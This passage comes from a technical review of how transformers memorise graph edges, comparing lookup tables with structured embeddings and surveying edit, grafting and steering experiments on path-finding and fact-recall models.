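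The two formulas at the start of this section are extremes, and a trained network can combine them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers do, because transformer embeddings are less orderly than those of a model with no inner layer. They also note that the structured vectors may be in a later layer instead of the embeddings. They have no clean way to tell how much of the graph a deep network stores in the arrangement of the vectors and how much in the matrices that act on them.

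Even for *ALPINE*'s one-layer models, scoring the two terms of W^M′ separately would show only roughly where the graph is stored. If the edges appeared only in the term that passes through the feed-forward layer, that layer still might not be a lookup table. It might only select directions in which the embeddings already encode the graph.

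## What decides between a lookup table and structured embeddings

A network with trainable embeddings and a matrix between them can store a graph's edges as either a lookup table or structured embeddings. Both predict the right neighbours, so the training data alone can't explain why the network learns one rather than the other. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible explanations for why structured embeddings appear so often, and found that none is sufficient.

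### Global supervision and limited capacity

Structured embeddings may form because path-finding examples teach the model which distant nodes belong together. The edge-only runs in the previous section are evidence against this, because structure formed even though no training example was longer than two nodes.

The model appears to have room for a lookup table, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain why it learns structured embeddings instead. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a layer with embedding size m and at least m² parameters can store roughly m² associations, even if the embeddings never change. Their embedding size of 384 gives room for about 147,000 associations, and their 50,001-node graph has 100,000 edges counting both directions.

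They also ran a control on the tiny graphs. Their simplest network has an embedding layer, one 512 × 512 matrix, and an output layer that reuses the embeddings. When they froze the random embeddings, only the matrix could learn, so it had to store the edges as a lookup table, and it fitted every edge. When they unfroze the embeddings and changed nothing else, the network developed structured embeddings instead. Structure also formed without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), so these aren't necessary either.

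The control is convincing for tiny graphs. For the large path-star graphs, the only evidence that a lookup table would fit is the parameter count. The 12-layer transformer with frozen embeddings failed to find paths in these graphs even after 50,000 passes through the data, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't report how many edges it had memorised. If it had missed many edges, its failure would be weak evidence that lookups are hard to chain.

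### Ease of optimisation

On the tiny graphs, gradient descent found a lookup table faster than structured embeddings. This counts against another possible explanation, that it favours structured embeddings because a lookup table takes longer to find. With frozen embeddings and a learning rate of 0.1, the wide network learned a lookup table in two steps. Structured embeddings took about 100 steps on the tiny path-star graph, and about 200 in a wider set of plots.

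The lookup table forms quickly, as we would expect from the gradient calculation for *ALPINE*'s simplified transformer, where a single step from zero wrote every edge into W^M. Random embeddings in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the same thing happens with them, up to a rotation. Structured embeddings need information from more distant nodes. In the simplest model, each step adds a little of the neighbours' vectors to a node's own vector, so information from a node five edges away takes at least five steps to arrive.

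The different learning rates exaggerate the gap between 2 steps and 100 or 200. The slower plots used rates of 0.01 and 0.001, and a rate of 0.1 was too high for the structure to form. Two steps at 0.1 and 200 steps at 0.001 have the same product of rate and steps. The timings also come from separate runs, one with frozen embeddings and one without, so they don't show a single model replacing its lookup table with structured embeddings. They do show that structured embeddings don't form merely because a lookup table is hard to find.

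### Compactness

The last proposal is that gradient descent prefers the shorter description of the data, and that structured embeddings are shorter. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the number of bits that each kind of storage needs for a graph with |V| nodes and |E| edges:

- **Lookup table:** |E| log |V| bits, because each edge has to name one node. Storing both directions doubles this.
- **Structured embeddings:** |V| m log Δ bits, where m is the number of dimensions and Δ is the number of distinguishable positions along each one.

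The size of a lookup table therefore grows with the number of edges, and the size of structured embeddings grows with the number of nodes. In a path-star graph or a ring, the two numbers are almost equal. For a path-star graph with 10,000 arms of six nodes each, counting the root, a lookup table needs about 15.6 bits per edge, or 31 for both directions. Structured embeddings need about 34 bits per node, based on the rough estimate that log 10,000 dimensions are enough to keep the arms apart, with six positions in each.

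A second comparison uses the size of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. This is at most √|E| for a one-way lookup table and at least about √|V| for embeddings. The lookup table's figure covers only its matrix, not its keys. Including the keys would raise it, but on a sparse graph only by a constant factor. Constant factors might matter to gradient descent. The best counterevidence is that structure also appeared on tiny graphs when the transformer trained on only one direction of each edge, where by this count the two kinds of storage are equally compact.

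None of this applies to denser graphs. *ALPINE*'s 500-node graphs have about 25 edges per node, so a lookup table for them could be much longer than a set of embeddings, if a few dimensions are enough to capture the graph.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also consider gradient descent's known tendency to fill in a matrix's missing entries as simply as possible. They doubt that it applies, since edge training specifies whether each pair is an edge. But they concede that the logits aren't fully determined, so the tendency could still have some effect.

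### Starting weights and learning rate

The clearest evidence about what determines whether a network learns a lookup table or structured embeddings comes from changing the training settings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the 512-dimensional network on a ring for 10,000 steps under each of the settings below. The first column gives the standard deviation of the starting embeddings.

| Start | Learning rate | Regularisation | Result |
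|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | none | structured (margin 7.87) |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | none | structured, but weaker |
| 1 | 0.0001 | none | lookup table (margin −0.75) |
| 1 | 0.1 | none | more structured |
| 1 | 0.0001 | weight decay of 10 | more structured, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | dropout of 0.4 | more structured, with zigzags |

The dropout run also used a higher learning rate than the lookup run, so we can't credit dropout with the whole change.

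A short calculation suggests why the embeddings' starting size matters. The score of an edge is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). A small gradient step on this score, with learning rate η, raises it by η|Φ(u)|²|Φ(v)|² through W and by η|WΦ(v)|² through the embedding of u. If the entries of W start with a standard deviation of 0.02, the two amounts are about equal for small embeddings, but for large ones the first is about 2,500 times the second. With large embeddings, W can therefore fit the edges before the embeddings move much, leaving little error to reshape them. Adam-style optimisers would change the ratio for large embeddings but not which amount is larger. The calculation doesn't explain why a learning rate of 0.1 brought the structure back, since the rate cancels out of the ratio.

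### Spectral bias in two-layer models

To find out where the structure comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle matrix. What remains resembles Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. The score of two nodes is just the dot product of their embeddings. If V is the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, each step of gradient descent changes it by

ΔV = ηCV, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ,

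where P contains the model's probabilities and D the neighbour counts. If the starting vectors are long and nearly orthogonal, each node scores highest with itself, and P is close to the identity matrix.

On the ring of six from the previous section, C then has eigenvalue 0 for the pattern with all nodes equal, −1 for the hexagon, −3 for the pattern that goes twice around the circle, and −4 for alternating signs. Each step multiplies a pattern by 1 plus η times its eigenvalue. If C stayed the same, ten steps at a learning rate η of 0.1 would leave 35% of the hexagon, 3% of the twice-around pattern and 0.6% of the alternating one.

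But C changes as the vectors shrink. Each node assigns less probability to itself, and the eigenvalues rise. The hexagon's eigenvalue reaches zero first, when the corners are about 1.08 from the centre. At that point each node assigns probability 0.39 to itself, 0.22 to each neighbour, 0.07 to each node two steps away and 0.04 to the opposite node. The hexagon stops shrinking, while the twice-around and alternating patterns still have negative eigenvalues and continue to fade. This bias towards the graph's leading eigenvectors is called spectral bias.

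This argument doesn't depend on the number of embedding dimensions. In the experiments on the ring and the grid, 100-dimensional embeddings ended up using only two dimensions. Earlier theories of such models relied on a shortage of dimensions, regularisation, early stopping or training on longer walks, but the experiments used none of these. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' proof is partial because it assumes that softmax preserves the eigenvectors, which they observed but couldn't derive. On some graphs, very long training can make all the vectors alike.

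Spectral bias explains how training on single edges can produce information about distant nodes. It doesn't explain why a model learns this structure instead of a lookup table, because a two-layer model has no matrix to hold an ordinary lookup table. The model could have used a substitute with one dimension per edge, in which each node has a 1 for every edge it touches. This would have fit, since the ring and the grid have far fewer than 100 edges, but training still produced the eigenvectors. In a deeper model, the middle matrix links these patterns to one another, so they don't grow or fade independently and the argument no longer holds.

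### Structure that a heatmap hides

The zigzags described earlier come from eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. They can make a similarity heatmap misleading because a dot product between two embeddings cannot include the eigenvalues' minus sign.

Suppose a model stores the six-node ring exactly. Each pattern's length matches the size of its eigenvalue, and the middle matrix or separate output vectors supply the signs. The table shows the cosine similarities of the input embeddings, with and without an edge from each node to itself.

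| Edges in the training data | 1 step apart | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ring only | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ring and self-edges | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first row, a heatmap would show no similarity between neighbours, although flipping the signs of two patterns in the embeddings recovers the whole graph. Self-edges raise every eigenvalue by 1, which weakens the alternating pattern and strengthens the hexagon. Similarity then falls steadily with distance.

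### Memorisation without distances

Reddy and colleagues reported the near-zero correlations for the chain and the ring as part of a wider comparison of graphs, published in November 2026. Their main models had eight layers, an embedding size of 128 and about 1.6 million parameters, and each graph had 60 nodes. The graphs were a chain, a ring, a star, a 3-regular graph (three edges at every node) and a small-world graph, made by linking each node in a ring to its four nearest nodes and then redirecting 20% of the links at random. Only the small-world graph had two-way edges in the main experiment.

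The first three numeric columns below give the rank correlation between graph distance and vector distance. The last column, trustworthiness, measures whether nodes with nearby vectors are also neighbours in the graph. A trustworthiness score of 0.5 is chance.

| Graph | Final layer | Input embeddings | Final layer, all edges two-way | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chain | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
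| ring | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 3-regular | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| small-world | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The correlation is undefined for the star because all its reachable pairs are one step apart. Reddy and colleagues also measured distortion, the ratio between the most stretched and the most compressed pair of nodes. Distortion was 64 on the chain and 62 on the ring. On both graphs, it would be 59 if all vectors were equally far apart, as with the random keys of a lookup table, because graph distances run from 1 to 59. On the small-world graph, distortion was 8.4.

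As the embedding size grew from 32 to 64, 128 and 256, the correlation for the 3-regular graph fell from 0.62 to 0.54, 0.33 and 0.28, while the correlation for the small-world graph stayed between 0.62 and 0.65. Limited capacity may therefore encourage structure on some graphs, although structure can form without it. Having fewer dimensions than nodes can't be the whole reason, because the 3-regular graph's correlation was still falling once there were more dimensions than nodes.

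Reddy and colleagues attribute the differences to symmetry. If many nodes are interchangeable, they argue, many arrangements solve the task equally well and training does not favour one that respects distance. Their own symmetry counts fit this explanation poorly. The one-way chain has no symmetries, yet it showed no structure. A small-world graph with no redirected links has 120 symmetries and still reached 0.56, compared with 0.66 after redirecting 20% of the links. They recognise that nodes can be interchangeable for the task without being symmetric in the graph, but this makes the explanation harder to test.

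A simpler explanation is that nodes with the same successors need similar outputs, which pulls their vectors together. In a one-way chain or ring, no two nodes share a successor. A one-way ring stored with separate input and output vectors also has no leading patterns for spectral bias to favour, because all its singular values (the sizes of its independent patterns) equal 1. In the small-world graph, nearby nodes share many successors. Even a table with separate scores for every node reached a correlation of 0.21 there, and embeddings with one linear layer reached 0.55.

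This removes some of the conflict with the results of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who mostly trained on two-way edges. On a two-way ring without self-edges, zigzags could also lower the correlation without loss of structure. Some disagreement remains, because their transformer developed structure on tiny graphs even with one-way edges. That transformer used the same vectors for input and output, which may matter.

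### What the optimiser changes

*Muon Learns Facts Better* (October 2026) studies how quickly a model learns associations that depend on both a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital" leading to Paris. When there are more subjects than relations, gradient descent learns the relation first, so for a while the model tends to answer with the wrong capital. The ratio of the subject's learning time to the relation's grows roughly as the square root of the number of subjects divided by the number of relations, which is about 2 for 64 subjects and 16 relations. Under an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, the ratio stays near 1.

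A simplified form of Adam behaves differently with one-hot embeddings than with vectors like the ±½ ones in the first section, and some combinations of the two reverse the order of learning. Rotating one kind into the other does not affect gradient descent or Muon. In a test on 8,192 fictional people with six attributes each, a 35-million-parameter language model trained with plain gradient descent made little progress on identifying the person before step 10,000. With Muon it made progress much earlier, though all the optimisers reached similar accuracy after step 30,000.

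The theory holds the embeddings fixed, so it covers only how lookup tables are learned. It still suggests that the optimiser could affect which kind of storage the network uses. Spectral bias depends on some patterns fading faster than others, and Muon evens out the rates at which a matrix learns different patterns. *Muon Learns Facts Better* cites experiments in which a simplified Muon hindered the discovery of representations shared across tasks. Repeating the ring experiments with Muon would show whether it also favours lookup tables over structured embeddings.

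### The dispute over transitive reachability

Wang and colleagues concluded that transformers miss transitive reachability, but the path-star models found routes to leaves without having trained on those routes. The results conflict even by *ALPINE*'s own measure. Training covers only single edges on a held-out arm of six nodes, so the root and the leaf form a pair of degree 3 or more, and *ALPINE*'s models did badly on such pairs.

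*ALPINE*'s theory is compatible with the path-star result. The theory assumes fixed one-hot embeddings, which rules out structured ones, and the path-star transformer also failed when its embeddings were frozen. It is unclear why *ALPINE*'s standard transformers also had trouble, even though they could train their embeddings.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that those models trained only on paths and never memorised edges separately. The models' training data did contain every edge as a one-edge path. So did the data of Zhong and colleagues, whose next-node models also did worse on pairs of higher degree. A one-edge path differs from an edge example, though, because a model can complete the path by copying the target, as with D1, but has to recall the neighbour in an edge example.

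The loss that Wang and colleagues give for standard transformers covers every position, so in "1 2 1 2" the model is also trained to predict the first 2 from the first 1, which amounts to an edge example. But in "1 4 1 2 3 4" the same position trains it to predict 4 from 1, although the graph has no edge from 1 to 4. *ALPINE*'s models were therefore trained on every edge, but mixed with pairs of nodes that are further apart. Adding separate two-token edge examples, with a marker to distinguish them from paths, would test whether this mixing matters.

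Reverse edges are a stronger candidate for the deciding factor. The large path-star models needed them, and *ALPINE*'s random graphs have none. Marked edge examples could include reverse edges without making backward moves legal in a path.

The type of graph probably matters as well. On a path-star graph, the model makes one choice, and closeness to the leaf identifies the right arm. In *ALPINE*'s 100-node graphs, each node has about ten neighbours, counting edges in both directions, so most pairs are only two or three steps apart and distance does little to identify the route. Reachability also depends on direction, which a plain dot product can't represent. However, Khona and colleagues found transformers using embedding distances on graphs without cycles, although their test paths overlapped with the training paths.

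Embedding size is the least likely cause. *ALPINE* used at most about four nodes per embedding dimension, while the path-star graph with 10,000 arms of six nodes had about 130. Wider embeddings also didn't help Zhong and colleagues' next-node model on degree-2 pairs.

The studies also differ in depth and in the use of pause tokens, so comparing published results can't isolate one cause. Training the same transformer on a path-star graph and a random graph, each with and without reverse edges, would separate the two most plausible causes, graph type and reverse edges.

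## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the stored graph

W^M after training on one-edge paths and the transfer matrix W^T in two-token training are two of the clearest edge tables described so far, but the model doesn't need either one to predict the next node in training. Reading out a table therefore can't show whether the model depends on it. To test that, an experimenter has to change the table and check whether the model's moves change as predicted, and by more than they do after an unrelated change of the same size.

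### Weakening one edge in a lookup table

In the simplified transformer, the logit of next node k is W^M(i,k) + W^V(j,k) for current node i and target j. Lowering W^M(i,k) by δ therefore multiplies the odds of k against each other next node by e^(−δ) for every target when the current node is i. The odds among the other next nodes stay the same, and so do the predictions at every other current node.

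Take the chain 1→2→3→4 with the dead end 2→5. Suppose that at node 2, heading for node 4, the logits are 4 for node 3, 2 for node 5 and 0 for the rest. We then lower W^M(2,3) by 3:

| Next node | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 84.0% | 1 | 20.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 11.4% | 2 | 56.4% |
| 1, 2 and 4 (each) | 0 | 1.5% | 0 | 7.6% |

The odds of node 3 against node 5 drop from 7.4 to 0.37, a factor of e^(−3) (about 0.05), and the model now usually walks into the dead end. The odds of node 5 against node 1 are still 7.4, and moves from nodes 1 and 3 are unchanged.

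Lowering W^V(4,3) by 3 would have the same effect on this move, but it would also make node 3 less likely from every other current node when the target is node 4. It would not affect the move from 2 to 3 when the target is node 3. Trying a few other prompts would therefore distinguish a weakened edge from weakened reachability. Column shifts don't matter, because the prediction is about the change in an entry, not its starting value.

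These results follow by arithmetic for the simplified transformer, so the experiment would be informative only for a standard transformer, where the readout W^M′ relies on an approximation. If weakening an edge lowered its log-odds by different amounts for different targets, the model would be combining the current node and target in a way that two separate tables can't express.

The odds can change without changing the route, because W^V alone can keep the right node ranked first, as in the model trained on one-edge paths. An experimenter should therefore record both the odds and the routes.

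### Moving one node in a ring

Suppose the embeddings store the graph, as in the six-node ring whose nodes sit at the corners of a hexagon. Each vector has length 1, and the score of two nodes is the dot product of their vectors. To remove the link between nodes 0 and 1, we can subtract half of node 0's vector from node 1's vector, which is the smallest change to node 1's vector that makes their score zero.

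| Score of node 1 with node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hexagon, before | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| hexagon, after | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| lookup table, before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lookup table, after | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every score that involves node 1 changes, and because dot products are symmetric, that is 11 of the 36 ordered pairs. Node 3, which was two steps from node 1, now scores as high as node 0. Deleting the edge 1→0 from a lookup table with orthogonal keys changes only that pair and leaves the reverse edge 0→1 intact. Other moves within the plane would also lower the 1→0 score, but each would leave node 1's scores unchanged for at most one pair of opposite nodes.

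Editing a matrix doesn't avoid the problem if the embeddings have structure. Suppose a model has hexagon embeddings with a matrix W between them, and we subtract δΦ(0)Φ(1)ᵀ from W to weaken the edge 0→1. The score of any pair u→v then falls by

δ × (Φ(u)·Φ(0)) × (Φ(1)·Φ(v)).

No two corners of the hexagon are at right angles, so the edit changes all 36 scores. The score for 3→4, on the far side of the ring, falls exactly as much as the score for 0→1, because the dot products of node 3 with node 0 and of node 4 with node 1 are both −1. With random 120-dimensional embeddings, the same edit changes node 0's other scores by only about 9% of δ, and the scores of pairs that include neither node 0 nor node 1 by less than 1%. The pattern of side effects is therefore evidence of how the model stores the graph, whichever weights we edit.

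### A control of equal size

An edit can also do damage simply by disturbing the weights. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports an attempt to improve an already patched language model at spatial reasoning. GPT-6 Astra examined the model's weights and activations and proposed changing 85,519 values in four feed-forward matrices, to strengthen a direction that seemed to separate early from late stages of failed reasoning. Before the edit, the model answered 34 of 128 questions correctly in one part of the benchmark and 69 of 200 in the other. The edit lowered these scores to 31 and 65, and a random change of matching size lowered them to 26 and 67. Because the random change also reduced both scores, the lower scores after the proposed edit are not proof that the direction mattered.

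Useful controls for a single-edge edit would be lowering a different entry in the same row by δ and adding a random change of the same total size to the same matrix. The log-odds of the chosen edge should fall much more after the real edit than after either control.

An edit can also fail even when the model uses the stored graph. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that a transformer may build and use a model of its environment across several layers, so controlling it may require changes at more than one layer. An edit to one copy of an edge might have no effect because a later layer supplies the edge again.

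### Editing one fact in a ring

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of editing a structured graph. They arranged 2,048 entities in three independent random cycles. In each cycle, eight relations linked each entity to the entities one to four places away in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on random walks through these facts recalled 94% to 99% of them, depending on the cycle, and its internal vectors formed rings in the right order.

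They then changed single facts with ROME, a method that adds one outer product to a feed-forward matrix, much like the edit to W above. A typical edit replaces an entity's true neighbour in the model's output with an entity one to four places away from it. The table gives the average effect on facts from a cycle that ROME was set to preserve.

| Distance between old and new answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
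|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in recall (percentage points) | −1.9 | −66.7 | −75.5 | −75.4 |
| Distortion of the vectors | 1.8 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 27.3 |

The cycles are independent, so the new fact doesn't logically imply any of these losses. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average. For these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss.

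The distortion score is the overall change in distances between entities, divided by the size of the original distances. A score of 20.8 is possible only if the distances became about 20 times as large, so the longer edits did much more than rearrange a ring. Some of the damage may come from the size of the change, and a random edit of equal size to the same matrix would show how much. Nishi and colleagues consider the link between distance, distortion and accuracy compelling evidence, but not proof, of a causal connection.

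They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, a pre-trained language model whose vectors for the months form a ring. They changed the model's answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. As the false answers went from one to three months off, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

### A feed-forward layer that accepts new facts

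ROME assumes that feed-forward layers store facts. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing the facts while keeping the layer. In their experiments, 4,096 people have between 2 and 16 relations each. Every relation is a random bijection, which pairs each person with one answer and uses each answer once, so the facts contain no pattern a model could exploit.

The logarithmic embedding size described earlier requires trained embeddings. With 16 relations, trained embeddings needed only 128 dimensions for perfect recall, while frozen random embeddings needed 512. When Ravfogel and colleagues also fixed the feed-forward layer's width, the size required with frozen embeddings grew roughly in proportion to the number of people.

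The replacement test had four steps:

1. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that recovers the answer's vector from a person's embedding.
2. They drew a completely new set of random facts.
3. They calculated embeddings from which the same linear maps would recover the new answers, and gave these to the people.
4. They asked the model about the new facts without retraining any other weights.

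The frozen model reached substantial accuracy on facts it had never seen. If the feed-forward layer had been a table keyed to the old embeddings, it would have had no entries for the new ones. The layer had instead learned a general method for selecting the part of a person's vector that matches the relation in the question. The test required newly calculated vectors because swapping two people's existing embeddings would have swapped their answers under either kind of storage.

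For path models, this confirms that edges appearing in the feed-forward term of W^M′ need not be stored in the feed-forward layer's weights. The result doesn't extend to models with frozen random embeddings, which have to store their facts in the other weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues also made the smallest change to the model's internal vector for a person that should swap the answer for one relation. In models with enough dimensions, that answer changed as intended and the answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. Moving a vector disturbs every pair in the hexagon, but these results show that it need not do so in every model. If the vector has separate room for each outgoing edge, an experimenter can change one edge at a time.

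When the vectors were too small, crowding led the models to confuse one relation with another. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of wrong answers were correct for the same person but a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At similar accuracy, this mistake made up 39% of errors in models with frozen embeddings, compared with 84% without freezing.

### Grafting weights from one model to another

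A clean, successful edit doesn't prove that the edited weights originally held the fact, because a new weight can override information stored elsewhere. Later work cited in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers can change a fact by editing many different places in a language model.

Nief and colleagues compare a model before and after fine-tuning on new facts. As the model reads a sentence, they choose which version's weights to use for each component at each token. A few fine-tuned weights are sufficient if adding them to the old model produces the new fact, and necessary if the fact disappears when they are returned to their old values and all other weights stay fine-tuned. Replacing activations distinguishes sufficiency from necessity less well, because it also overwrites what earlier layers supplied.

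The experiments tested four language models with about one to several billion parameters, mainly on invented films with real actors. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none of it. For some models and sentences, either place alone was enough, so a fact can have two routes to the output. In Gemma and Llama 3, the part learned at the last token was mainly in the attention output matrices and the feed-forward layers of the last quarter of the network.

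These results show where facts added in fine-tuning are stored, but facts learned from the start may be stored differently. In these tests, an answer counts as correct if it is among the model's top five tokens, which is a generous standard for path-finding because a single wrong node breaks the route.

### Steering a model through Manhattan

The closest causal test of a graph memorised in training is in *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026). They studied a 48-layer transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 on random walks through Manhattan. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", so the model has to infer which intersection it has reached. Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed a map from the model's outputs and found it incoherent.

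Beckmann and colleagues instead looked for a direction in the model's activations for each of the 4,516 intersections. To test whether the model uses these directions, they changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. They counted an intersection as a success if the next predicted move led from the new position to the destination in at least one test scene. By this lenient criterion, 99.3% of the intersections they could test were successes.

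A second intervention recovered the streets, in effect an adjacency table, by inserting the direction for one intersection, giving the model a move, and measuring which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

The model also represents the compass direction of the destination. Removing this information left its moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations. This resembles the distinction in *ALPINE* between A, which determines the legal moves, and R, which determines the useful ones.

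Illegal moves mostly occurred when the signal for the true intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. In one common type of failure, removing the interference reduced the probability of illegal moves by 90%. Beckmann and colleagues compared such repairs with random edits of the same size. A model with an accurate map can therefore produce an incoherent set of routes, just as a model can produce correct routes without needing its table. But all these interventions change activations, so they don't establish which weights store the streets.

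Researchers have run similar tests on graphs supplied in the prompt. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) replaced late activations with those from a prompt about another graph, which raised the scores of the other graph's edges, including edges missing from the original prompt. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) blocked a model's access to the states between its position and its goal, and concluded that the model does not plan a path through them.

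### Models built around a graph

Some designs make the graph explicit from the start. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) replaces each feed-forward layer of a language model with 128 learned vectors (centroids) and a 128 × 128 matrix of scores for moving between them. The layer matches each token's vector to some centroids, uses the matrix to find a destination, and outputs the difference between the destination and the starting point.

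When Zanarini and colleagues switched off this memory in the trained model, the share of repeated four-word sequences in its text rose from 2% to 82%. The model clearly depends on the memory, but the test removes the centroids along with the edges, so it doesn't show whether the edges themselves matter. They may matter little, because the matrix adds only a number between 0 and 1 to each destination's score, which can change the odds between two destinations by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. In the trained model, the largest transition probabilities averaged below 0.283, which corresponds to a factor of only about 1.3. Scores based on the token itself have no such limit. Zanarini and colleagues leave the obvious control, replacing the edges with uniform or shuffled ones, to future work.

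In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) train a transformer to predict what an agent will see next in a room of 15 × 20 positions with only four distinct observations. A bottleneck forces its internal state into one of 1,000 codes. After training, they count how often one code follows another, keep the frequent transitions as a graph, and pass it to a separate program that finds shortest paths.

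The resulting paths were as short as possible, but the separate program planned them. They show that the extracted map is good, not that the transformer plans with it. The map also comes from counting activations rather than reading weights. A version of the transformer trained to predict only one observation ahead was about as accurate as one trained to predict three (98.9% against 99.1%), but its map was over four times as far from the true map.

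In both designs, the researchers chose the parts that make the graph readable. The Graph Memory Transformer also has five extra training losses to keep its memory orderly. An ordinary transformer has no such parts or losses, so being able to read the graph in these models is not evidence that an ordinary transformer stores a graph in the same form, or in any single place.

### The missing edge experiment

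Wang and colleagues compared W^M′ with the adjacency matrix but did not edit W^M′. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have edited single edges in an *ALPINE*-style model and measured the effect on its routes. Work on removing knowledge usually has larger targets. For example, *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) erases whole image classes and sets of training examples.

The simplest edit would add a feed-forward hidden unit that responds to node i and lowers the logit of node k. For a 100-node graph and 120-dimensional embeddings, there is generally an output vector that changes only that logit, ignoring the final normalisation. For a 500-node graph there generally isn't, so the edit would also change the logits of other nodes. But even a successful edit wouldn't show where the model had stored the edge, because the added unit would suppress the move from i to k regardless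 of the edge's location.

Grafting would be more informative. One could train a model on a graph with one edge missing, then fine-tune it on paths that cross that edge. Fine-tuning matters because two models trained separately would generally arrange their internal coordinates differently, so their weights wouldn't fit together. One could then combine the old embeddings with the new feed-forward layer, and vice versa. If the feed-forward layer is a lookup table, the new layer should add the edge to the old model and leave most other moves unchanged. If the embeddings hold the edge, the new embeddings should add it even with the old layer, and any side effects should show whether the embeddings list neighbours separately or encode distances.

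The answer may depend on the model's width. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) traced how five-layer models recall a node's neighbours in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*. The neighbours emerged gradually across the layers in models with 96 dimensions, but the embedding layer alone supplied all of them in models with 192. Tracing follows contributions without changing any weights, so the grafting experiment would also test whether those contributions determine the model's moves.
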